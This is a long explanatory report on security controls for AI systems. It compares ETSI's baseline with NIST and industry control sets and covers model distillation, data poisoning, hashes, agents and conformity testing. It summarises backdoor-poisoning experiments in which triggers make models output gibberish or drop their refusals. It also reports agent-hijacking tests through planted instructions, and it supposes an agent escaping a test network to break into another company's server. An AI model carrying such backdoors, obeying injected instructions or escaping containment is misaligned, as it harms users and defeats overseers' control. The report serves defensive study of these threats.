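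Missed frauds can also make the next model worse. If the company retrains before customers complain, up to 600 of the month's 1,000 frauds enter the training data as legitimate payments, and a successful evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack without further effort by the criminals. The risk is greatest in the fast-changing markets where the company in ETSI's scenario lets the model learn continuously. Waiting two months for complaints would give cleaner labels, but the model would be two months out of date. A reasonable compromise is to learn quickly from confirmed frauds and wait before treating unreported payments as legitimate.

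## The model-provider and open-access scenarios: protecting a language model before and after release

A language model may stay on its developer's servers, as a fraud model normally does, or it may end up on thousands of other people's computers. In the LLM Provider scenario, the provider keeps the weights and customers query the model through an API. In the Open-Access LLM scenario, the developer lets anyone download the weights. Both developers face much the same threats before release. Afterwards, the provider can still monitor, limit and change its model, but the open-access developer mostly can't.

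### Protecting the weights and the answers

A competitor can copy a provider's model by stealing the weights or by training another model on its answers. Stealing the weights is harder, but the thief then has the whole model and can retrain it for any purpose. ETSI suggests that the provider encrypt the weights, isolate their storage and set up alerts for access to them. It mentions alerts for unusually large downloads only in the Open-Access LLM paragraph, although a provider that never plans to publish its weights has more to lose from such a download.

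Training a new model on another model's answers is a kind of model extraction called distillation. The copied model is called the "teacher" and the new one the "student". The student never receives the teacher's weights but can pick up some of its skills.

Provision 5.2.2-2, on protecting APIs, covers this risk. Besides limits on requests, ETSI suggests that the provider use software to look for sudden spikes in repetitive queries.

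A daily query limit works well against a single account. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 queries a day and a rival wants 15 million answers. With one account, the rival would need 15,000 days, or about 41 years.

| Accounts | Queries in 30 days | Time to collect 15 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | About 41 years |
| 50 | 1.5 million | 300 days |
| 500 | 15 million | 30 days |

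With 500 accounts, the rival finishes in a month and no account exceeds its limit. If the provider halves the limit, the rival needs 1,000 accounts, and every honest customer loses half their allowance. The limit is useful because it makes copying more expensive, but it can't stop a company with a large budget.

Some copying requires too few answers for a limit to prevent it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In the example above, one account could collect 5,000 answers in five days.

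The provider has to compare accounts to notice a large campaign. Hundreds of accounts might share a payment card or a network address, or send nearly identical prompts. Checking for a sudden spike, which is ETSI's example, would not reveal 500 accounts that each send a steady 1,000 queries a day. Repetition is also a weak signal, because a translation agency may legitimately send a million similar requests. Provision 5.2.2-2 doesn't require a provider to link accounts, so a provider with a simple per-user limit could plausibly claim to meet it.

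The provider can also reveal less in each answer, since a student model usually learns more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone. But in the entry on making outputs easy for people to assess, ETSI suggests that the provider show confidence scores and summaries of the model's reasoning. A summary seems a reasonable compromise, because it helps a customer check the answer and gives a copier less than the full reasoning would. The provider can't withhold much more, because a copier can still train on any answer that is useful enough to sell.

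### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The alleged targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The example above is similar in scale, since 15 million answers of 500 tokens each would come to 7.5 billion tokens.

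The alleged methods exploit the weaknesses of per-account limits. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Requests also went through cloud providers, through resellers that hide who the customer is, and through proxies known as "transfer stations", which got around geographic restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. A provider may see a reseller as one large customer and be unable to tell which of the reseller's users is collecting training data.

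Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These companies are well placed to see what happens on their systems, but they also compete with the firms they accuse.

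A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to the US official. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

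The Chinese officials have a point about distillation, which is common and not in itself illegal. The three US agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research. The agencies object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the providers' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

It is less clear how much the copying helped. The US agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as providers get better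 at detecting distillation.

The evidence that companies collected American models' answers is much stronger than the evidence about what they gained. Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own papers, several of which AsiaOne cites. But the number of tokens collected doesn't show how good a model trained on them would have been without them. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and the companies that could do this have little reason to publish the result.

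For a provider that follows the baseline, how the copiers got in matters more than how much they gained. If the allegations are roughly right, companies with some of the best security teams in the industry failed to stop large-scale collection for well over a year. A smaller provider with the controls in the ETSI guide should expect to deter casual copiers and slow determined ones.

### Why the baseline asks for records of training data

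Both kinds of developer usually train on text from the public web, which strangers can edit. ETSI provision 5.2.4-2 requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

In these provisions, ETSI asks for records that let a Developer check whether a reported attack affected its data. The provisions do not guarantee that poisoned text is kept out, because nobody can read billions of web pages before training and a poisoned page may look harmless.

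The date matters because web pages change. Suppose an attacker edits an encyclopedia article on 3 March and the editors restore it on 5 March. A developer that copied the article on 4 March has the poisoned text, while one that copied it on 6 March does not. Neither could tell which version it has from the web address alone. However, recording the date is only recommended, so a developer could meet the binding requirement with records too vague to show whether its copy was poisoned.

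Another provision, 5.2.1-4.1, requires checking the data. ETSI suggests that the provider use automated scripts to check for bias, offensive language and duplicates. Removing duplicates would help against an attacker who posts the same page a thousand times, but none of these scripts checks for backdoors.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would make larger models safer, because the same share of a larger training set is more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

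They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers then gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. The rise exceeded 200 for every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

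For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If an attack required 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages in a few weeks, or generate them in minutes.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a half-trained open-access model with 6.9 billion parameters a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and how quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. A developer therefore can't count on later training to remove a backdoor.

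These results are a strong reason to doubt that size protects a model, but they don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a leading commercial one. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. A text-quality filter might well discard pages that end in random characters. It would be less likely to catch fluent text that teaches a model to recommend a particular piece of insecure code, but the main experiment didn't test that kind of attack.

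Ordinary tests before release could easily miss such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Good records would let a developer find all 250 documents quickly if they came from one website and somebody reported that site. If they came from 250 unconnected sites, the developer would need a list of them from someone else.

Even then, the developer has to decide what to do about a model that has already learned from the documents. Training a new one may take months. In the meantime, a provider that knows the trigger can probably start blocking every prompt that contains it within a day. An open-access developer can only warn people, and attackers can learn how to use the trigger from a public warning that includes it.

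### What a hash proves

An open-access developer can at least help users check that they have the right file. Under provision 5.2.4-1.2, ETSI suggests that the developer publish a hash for each version of the model on the download hub, on its own website and in its code repository. An intruder who replaces the model on the hub would then have to change the hash in all three places to avoid discovery. This partly makes up for a hash being weaker than a digital signature.

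A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, but not that it is safe. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on 250 poisoned documents and then published its hash, every user's check would still succeed. The check also protects only the users who run it. ETSI requires users to carry out due diligence on outside components, but only the guide suggests using hashes for this.

Hashes have a further limitation for open-access models, because people often change these models. A company may train the model further, or store its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers. The resulting file has a different hash, whether the change was harmless or malicious. Whoever adapts a model and passes it on is a Developer under the baseline and must publish a new hash. That hash links the file to whoever adapted it, but not to the original model.

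Users need documentation to trace a model's history. ETSI suggests that the open-access team publish a model card, which describes the model's purpose, limits and test results, and a signed, machine-readable list of the components the model depends on. If a developer finds that a popular base model contains a backdoor, other companies can search these lists to see whether they use that model. The lists are only as complete as their writers make them, and ETSI calls this an "emerging field".

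The guide says the team should also publish a summary of its security tests, which helps a law firm decide whether the model suits confidential work. Publishing is riskier for this team than for a provider. A provider can fix a weakness before describing it, but some users of an open-access model will still be running the old version when the summary appears.

### Controls that end with the download

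Release removes most of the developer's control over how people use the model:

| Control | Provider that keeps the weights | Open-access developer after release |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Can limit every account | Cannot limit people who run their own copy |
| Monitoring | Can log requests and look for misuse | Learns only what users report |
| Exclusion | Can close an account | Can end a licence, but the copy still works |
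| Security fixes | Can change the model for all customers at once | Can publish a new version, but cannot install it |
| Recall | Can take the model offline | Can remove its own download page, but not existing copies |

Some of these controls pass to whoever runs the model. A bank that hosts an open-access model for its staff can log and limit their requests, and as a System Operator it must keep logs. ETSI suggests that the developer give customers guidelines on monitoring. These controls depend on the operator being willing to apply them, and a criminal who runs a copy at home is also its operator and won't keep logs.

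Provision 5.1.4-5 recommends telling End-users which uses the developer prohibits. ETSI suggests that the open-access licence ban misinformation campaigns and phishing. A licence may restrain a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it has little effect on anonymous fraudsters. ETSI also suggests watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the model's text so that investigators can identify the text later. Many watermarks depend on the software that chooses each word, which anyone running the model can replace.

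A provider knows who its customers are and can tell them about a security update. An open-access developer may not know who has downloaded the model, so ETSI suggests announcing new versions on community forums and a mailing list. Suppose 10,000 organisations run the model and 70% install a fix within a month. The other 3,000 still have the flaw, and attackers can learn about it from the announcement.

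ETSI also recommends automatic updates of the weights, which helps organisations that use the model unchanged. If the law firm in the scenario has trained its copy further on past cases, it would lose that training by switching to the new weights. It would have to repeat the training and test the result, so it might reasonably put off the update. For users who can't update, ETSI suggests that the developer recommend running the old version in an isolated environment.

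**Disposal.** Under provision 5.5.1-2, an organisation that retires a model must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. ETSI has the open-access team delete its training data, intermediate versions and unreleased models. ETSI does not mention the copies that other people have already downloaded, which the team could not delete.

Published weights also make it easier to attack the training data. Someone trying to extract names from confidential contracts can query a downloaded model millions of times, and nobody will see the attempts. A provider's output filters don't protect a downloaded model, so the open-access developer has to remove confidential material before training.

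The baseline covers little of this. ETSI acknowledges that some Developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models and refers readers to the guide. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 also refers them to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause contains none.

Openness has security benefits too. The law firm doesn't have to send its clients' documents to another company, and no provider can change the model without the firm's knowledge. Outsiders can also study an open model closely. Souly and colleagues could run their language-switching experiment because the developers of Pythia, the model they used, had published its code and many intermediate versions. Commercial providers would rarely give outside researchers that much access.

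### Whether built-in safeguards survive further training

The remaining protection is what the developer has trained into the model. ETSI suggests training the open-access model to refuse prohibited uses, and adding safety measures that restrict the legal model to legal work. These measures are included when someone downloads the weights, but that person can also retrain the model, which may remove them.

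Souly and colleagues tested how further training can change the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-access model from Meta that already refuses many harmful requests. Their training data included harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with a trigger and a harmful answer. Afterwards, the model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger and continued to refuse the others. The number of harmful examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

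The experiment tested hidden backdoors, not how easily someone could remove a model's refusals altogether. Removing them is probably easier, since the person doing it doesn't need to preserve normal behaviour when there is no trigger. The result does show that the kind of further training many companies do for ordinary reasons can overcome refusals. It also shows that a company could download an adapted model, see it refuse every harmful request in testing, and never discover the trigger.

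Keeping the weights private doesn't remove this risk if the provider lets customers train its model through an API. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their experiments by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. But a provider can inspect the customer's training data, test the adapted model and shut that model down. The developer of Llama can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

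An open-access developer should therefore treat trained refusals as protection against accidental and casual misuse. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is likely to give longer-lasting protection, because a model can't reproduce material it wasn't trained on. A determined user could still add the material through further training, but would have to find it first. ETSI suggests filtering the training data, though mainly to check its quality.

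### A small team in a market of large companies

The developer in ETSI's open-access scenario is a small organisation that relies on volunteers and a wiki. Such teams exist, but in 2026 the strongest open-access models come from well-funded companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. If the US accusations of copying are correct, some abilities copied from American providers may have returned to American products through models that the original providers can't monitor or withdraw.

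A weakness in one of these models can spread the same way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the models with low resistance to planted instructions in Google DeepMind's prompt injection tests. Every company that builds on such a model has to compensate for the weakness in its own product.

The guide fits these developers badly. Alibaba, for example, publishes weights and also sells access to its models, so it would have to combine both scenarios. The Open-Access LLM paragraphs describe a formal review of the threat model before release as "not applicable to small organizations", and they also exempt small organizations from adopting a supply-chain security framework. Alibaba is not a small organization, but the guide has no other paragraph for a large company that publishes its weights.

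The binding provisions apply to developers of every size. Only the example controls become lighter for a small team, and neither document makes them stricter for a more capable or more widely used model. The baseline's closest equivalent to such scaling is the duty to give confidential weights proportionate protection, which has no purpose once the weights are public.

The lighter controls are a particular problem for testing. A provider can quickly correct a flaw it missed, but the same flaw may remain in thousands of copies of an open-access model, so an open-access developer has more reason to test thoroughly before release. For the small team, however, ETSI suggests light internal testing, help from volunteers, and outside experts "if resources allow".

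Requiring an expensive independent test for every release would go too far, because the developer of a harmless model that advises farmers on pests would pay as much as the developer of a powerful general-purpose one. Scaling the controls to each model's capability and reach would avoid this. Developers can test capability before release, but reach is harder to predict, since a model might end up with forty users or forty thousand.

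A developer could also release a capable model in stages, first through an API and later as a download. The API period would reveal some flaws while the developer could still fix them for everyone. ETSI similarly suggests giving selected customers an early test version under confidentiality agreements. But those customers host the model themselves, so one leak would end the trial early. With an API, the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

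## How US and industry control sets divide AI systems, and where agents fit

Large companies such as Alibaba fit none of ETSI's four scenarios well, partly because each scenario combines a type of model with a type and size of organisation. Two American sets of controls divide AI systems differently. NIST classifies them by how an organisation uses AI, while the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, classifies them by the organisation's role in the supply chain.

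### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a general catalogue of controls for threats ranging from hostile attacks to human error and natural disasters. An overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to one type of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI (NIST, 2025). According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, many organisations already apply the catalogue, and the security of an AI system depends closely on the ordinary IT it runs on.

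In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay, on predictive AI. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the SP 800-53 catalogue.
2. Assume that the organisation has already put the catalogue's "moderate" baseline in place. This is a standard selection of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm.
3. Take the attacks in NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and match them to controls in the catalogue.
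4. Tailor each control to the use case. NIST can change the requirement, suggest a value that the catalogue leaves open, or add an explanation.

For example, NIST matches model extraction (NISTAML.031 in the taxonomy) to control SC-07(10), which covers preventing data from leaving a system. That control is not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation with only the baseline in place would have to add it. In its explanation, NIST recommends testing whether an attacker can extract information about the model or its training data, and testing more often if the data is sensitive.

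NIST works through 11 controls in the outline and lists another 48 that it may include. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline. NIST includes the other five only to explain how they apply to AI.

NIST has done little tailoring so far. It adds an explanation to all 11 controls but changes none of the requirements. It suggests a value for only one control, the frequency of vulnerability scans. It recommends scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and otherwise at intervals the organisation chooses. This is not much more specific than the "regular" reviews in the ETSI baseline.

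### Five use cases and two workflows

NIST plans to cover five use cases:

- using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
- using predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or sorts items into categories
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI

In the outline for predictive AI, NIST describes two business workflows. In the first, a company uses sensor data to predict when its equipment will fail and automatically orders maintenance. In the second, an employer uses a model to scan CVs, predict which candidates will do well and carry out the first round of screening. Both organisations update their models with the results, such as the repairs the equipment actually needed or the candidates the employer hired.

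The main security difference between the two workflows is who supplies the input. A job applicant writes the CV and can try to disguise a weak one, but an outsider who wants to mislead the maintenance model first has to tamper with a sensor or its data. Each workflow covers both a model on the organisation's own computers and one that a cloud company hosts. NIST merged four planned workflows into these two, which avoids repetition but leaves the reader to work out which advice depends on hosting.

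An organisation can also combine overlays. A law firm that adapts a language model and offers it to clients as a chatbot could use the overlays for generative AI and for developers together. Under ETSI's scenarios, that firm faced conflicting advice on three provisions. Combined overlays should conflict less often, because NIST does not divide them by an organisation's size or business model, but nobody can check this until NIST has written them.

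The project is late. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to between April and June 2026 and planned two drafts, NISTIR 8605 on the method and NISTIR 8605A on predictive AI. Neither appears to have come out. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January outline for download after an update on 20 October 2026 and listed no draft. NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

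The October update also renamed the project, formerly called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The use cases are the same except for their names, and NIST now classes a model that predicts pump failures, for example, as "Predictive SI".

### Least privilege in the two formats

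NIST's entry for control AC-06, least privilege, corresponds most closely to ETSI's entry for provision 5.1.2-6, on an AI system's permissions:

| Field | NIST outline, AC-06 | ETSI guide, provision 5.1.2-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | In the SP 800-53 catalogue, not repeated in the entry | Quoted at the start of the entry |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | No such field |
| Phase of the system's life | Continuous | No such field, but the provision comes under design |
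| Assumptions | A system for managing identities across the organisation may already control access | No such field |
| Advice | Give people, services, models and pipelines the minimum access they need; consider a separate identity for each | For the chatbot, consider how it could misuse its connections, and have a specialist review its permissions |
| Attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, the codes for model poisoning and data poisoning | Described in words |
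| Versions for different systems | One text for both workflows | A paragraph for each scenario |

NIST's advice on separate identities is useful because a shared account makes an intrusion worse and harder to trace. Suppose an employer uses one account for the service that scores CVs and for its training pipeline, the automated process that prepares data and trains the model. Someone who steals the account's password from the scoring service can also alter the training data, and the logs will show only an account that was allowed to make the change.

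Anyone with a chatbot will find ETSI's advice easier to picture. NIST's single text does not explain what access a CV-screening model needs, or how a maintenance model's access needs differ.

The attack codes are NIST's main improvement on the ETSI guide. A company worried about model extraction can search for NISTAML.031 and find three of the 11 controls without reading the rest. But the mapping between codes and controls still has gaps. NIST says the control on automated monitoring, SI-04(02), should identify poisoning and evasion, but lists only the code for extraction, so someone searching for the evasion code would miss this control. Like ETSI, NIST doesn't indicate how much each control reduces the risk.

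### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) contained 243 control objectives for AI systems that run in the cloud. Version 1.1, released in 2026, has 247 objectives in 18 domains, such as data protection and physical security (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The Model Security domain has 13 controls on subjects such as poisoning and the protection of weights. Organisations can use a 320-question questionnaire to assess themselves or their suppliers.

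The matrix is a spreadsheet that classifies each control in five ways, including who is responsible for it, which phase of a language model's life it concerns and what category of threat it addresses. There are five roles, and the Alliance publishes separate guidance for each. If a local council offers a planning chatbot, they might fall as follows:

| Role | Organisation in the example |
|---|---|
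| Model Provider | The company that trained the language model |
| Orchestrated Service Provider | The company whose platform connects the model to the council's files |
| Application Provider | The contractor that built the chatbot |
| AI Customer | The council |
| Cloud Service Provider | The company that owns the servers |

Under the ETSI baseline, the contractor and the council could both be System Operators and would have to divide the duties in their contract. They can use the matrix as a starting point, but it doesn't settle every case, because a council that writes the chatbot's standing instructions does some of the Application Provider's work.

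The matrix has more than three times as many controls as the ETSI baseline has provisions, but much of it covers general security rather than AI. Bregkou compared the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and found that AIUC-1 had no equivalent for 104 of the 247 controls. Of these, 97 concerned matters such as physical security and human resources, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. The other seven were specific to AI and included a control against prompt injection, a surprising omission from a certification for agents.

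Bregkou lists similar comparisons with four other frameworks, including the EU AI Act, but none with the ETSI baseline. A company that already uses the matrix therefore has to work out for itself which of ETSI's 72 provisions it has met.

### How the designs compare

| | ETSI guide | NIST overlays | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of division | Four examples of an organisation and its system | Five ways of using or developing AI | Five roles in the supply chain |
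| Specificity | Concrete examples, a few with deadlines | General controls with explanations for AI | Control objectives, with guidance for each role |
| Assumed starting security | Little, since the baseline includes ordinary security | The moderate baseline and a working security programme | Little, since the matrix includes ordinary cloud security |
| Link from attack to control | Descriptions in words | Codes from NIST's taxonomy | Threat categories |

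The level of security that a control set assumes is already in place probably matters most in practice. A federal agency that already runs the moderate baseline would waste time reading instructions to keep an inventory. A small company that used only the predictive-AI overlay would get advice on identities for training pipelines without the basic controls that advice builds on. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and may change it.

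None of the three makes controls stricter as a system becomes more capable or more widely used. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, comes closer. Its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) includes illustrative risk tiers for AI and agents, so a bank's credit-scoring system could get more scrutiny than one that drafts meeting notes.

### Agents as a missing scenario

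An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. ETSI's guide defines agentic systems and "excessive agency", which roughly means that an AI system can do more than its task requires. But none of the four scenarios is about an agent. The baseline does not define agents, although its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them.

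The Chatbot App scenario comes closest to covering agents, since a chatbot that searches planning files and sends replies already uses tools. An agent differs in degree, because it may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result, while a chatbot usually answers one message and waits for the next.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how easily an attacker could take over an agent through indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles emails, files, messages and bank accounts. In each trial, a user gave the agent an ordinary task, and the agent came across text written to make it do something malicious.

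The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in earlier AgentDojo tests. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the company that runs the agent.

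These percentages are out of date because newer models resist injection far better. But the gap between 11% and 81% is another example of how much tests with known attacks can understate the risk.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always be enough, so some attacks must have kept failing while others worked nearly every time. The average doesn't show this difference, and it gives an unwanted email the same weight as a stolen file. One of the more successful attacks made the agent download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

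### When there is no attacker

An agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent might find a way out and break into another company's server to get information that would help it pass the test.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, checking that containment works before restarting the agents, and notifying the government.

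The ETSI baseline handles this kind of incident less well because it focuses on protecting AI systems from attack. A company could analyse every likely attacker without considering what its agent might do unprompted. Several provisions would still help. An agent without a password to another company's servers is less dangerous, whether it tries to access them because of a hidden instruction or because it is looking for a shortcut, and logs are useful in both cases.

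### What an agent scenario would need

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, contains short examples that ETSI could build on. In one, a company lets an agent manage purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

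Many of ETSI's existing provisions apply to this company, but the guide would have to explain what they mean for an agent:

| Provision | Verb | What an agent scenario could add |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1: inventory of assets | shall | List every agent, tool and stored password, including any agents that the first one creates |
| 5.1.2-6: permissions on other systems | shall | Give each agent its own identity, and check permissions at every action, not only at the start |
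| 5.1.3-1: analysis of threats | shall | Include harmful actions that no attacker requested |
| 5.2.5-1: testing before release | shall | Try new attacks repeatedly, and report results for each harmful action |
| 5.4.2-1: logging | shall | Record which agent acted, for whom, with which tool and after reading what |
| 5.1.4-1: human oversight | should | Specify which actions need approval and how staff can stop all the agents |

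Restricting each agent separately may not be enough when agents work together. Suppose a purchasing agent can approve orders but cannot pay, and a payment agent pays whatever the purchasing agent has approved. Each has only the permissions its job requires, but an attacker who controls the purchasing agent can still spend the company's money through the payment agent. The scenario should therefore cover what the agents can do together, and the payment agent should check orders against something the purchasing agent can't change, such as a list of suppliers that staff maintain.

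Human approval also has to be selective. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and each takes a minute to review, an employee would spend six hours and forty minutes a day on approvals, probably paying little attention by the end. The company could instead require approval for payments to new suppliers and let the agent look up prices by itself. A stop button, by contrast, takes little staff time until somebody needs it.

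Nobody seems close to filling the gap on agents in ETSI's guide. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* does not list agents among the topics of TR 104 159, ETSI's planned report on generative AI. Two of NIST's five use cases are about agents, but NIST plans to cover both in the last volume of its series. The Cloud Security Alliance has announced that it will add an annex on loss of human oversight and uncontrolled behaviour to its matrix, with a rollout in four phases from June 2026.

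In the meantime, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They also note that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence. Organisations in those sectors that have already gone beyond this advice have the greatest need for detailed controls, and a scenario limited to low-risk tasks would help them little.

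## How conformity is tested, and what a passed test shows

A company that says it follows the ETSI baseline may have to prove it to a customer or an auditor. The guide does not explain how, and ETSI suggests only that testers can use the guide's examples when they write a test plan.

ETSI refers readers of the baseline to TS 104 216, a technical specification on conformance assessment, for the test method. The baseline says this specification "provides guidance", but it was not ready when the baseline came out. In January 2026, wired-gov, a British public-sector news site, still described it as in development. It is unclear whether ETSI has finished it since. The baseline lists TS 104 216 among the references that conformance does not require, so an assessor could use another method even after its publication, unless a contract or certification scheme specified this one.

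Without an agreed method, each company or assessor has to design its own tests. So two suppliers can both say they have tested their chatbots against the baseline, even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month.

### Who checks, and what they look at

The cheapest form of assessment is a self-declaration, in which the supplier checks its own system and announces the result. The supplier knows the system best, but it has an incentive to report a pass because it wants to sell the system.

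In a customer audit, the buyer checks conformity. A council that is about to buy a planning chatbot could ask to see the supplier's test results and try some attacks itself. It has good reason to be strict, because its residents' data is at stake, but it may not employ anyone who knows how to attack a language model. A supplier with 200 customers also can't host an audit for each of them every year.

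Certification addresses both problems. An independent certifier assesses the system once and issues a certificate that every customer can use. The certifier should have the necessary skills, and an accreditation body usually checks that it does. But the supplier normally chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason not to be much stricter than its competitors. A detailed test specification limits this problem because it leaves the certifier less to decide.

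The assessor also has to establish what the claim covers. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a European report on assessment methods, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and persons as possible subjects of assessment. The ETSI baseline has requirements for several of these. Staff training concerns the organisation, while the duty to withstand attacks concerns a particular system. A bank might therefore train its staff very well but never test its fraud model. A useful claim would name the system and its version as well as the company.

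Assessors can inspect documents, test the system, or do both. For example, provision 5.2.2-5 requires a company to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. An assessor could read the plan and the minutes of the last exercise, or watch the staff restore yesterday's model on a spare server. The documents might look perfect even if the backups have been failing for months.

Inspecting documents takes little effort and can reveal things that a test can't, such as where training data came from. But most of the baseline's requirements call for paperwork, so an assessor could check most of the list without testing the AI.

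### The precedent of consumer devices

ETSI has already written tests for one security baseline, EN 303 645, its standard for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. That standard also grew out of a British code of practice. ETSI published it in June 2020 and the test specification, TS 103 701, in August 2021.

Under that specification, the manufacturer first fills in two forms. On one, it states which provisions the device meets. On the other, it gives the details the tester needs, such as every way of logging in to the device. The tester then runs two kinds of test case. A conceptual test checks whether the design the manufacturer described would meet the provision, and a functional test checks whether the device works as described. The result is a pass, a fail or "inconclusive".

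One provision, for example, requires that once a device is out of its factory state, every password be unique to that device or chosen by the user. In the conceptual test for a camera, the tester reviews how the manufacturer says it assigns passwords. In the functional test, the tester sets up the camera, looks at the password and searches for login methods that the manufacturer left off the form. Any tester would fail a camera that accepts "admin" as its password.

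A similar method would suit many of the AI baseline's provisions, including those on hashes, logs and inventories. It would also catch false statements, because the tester compares the form with the system.

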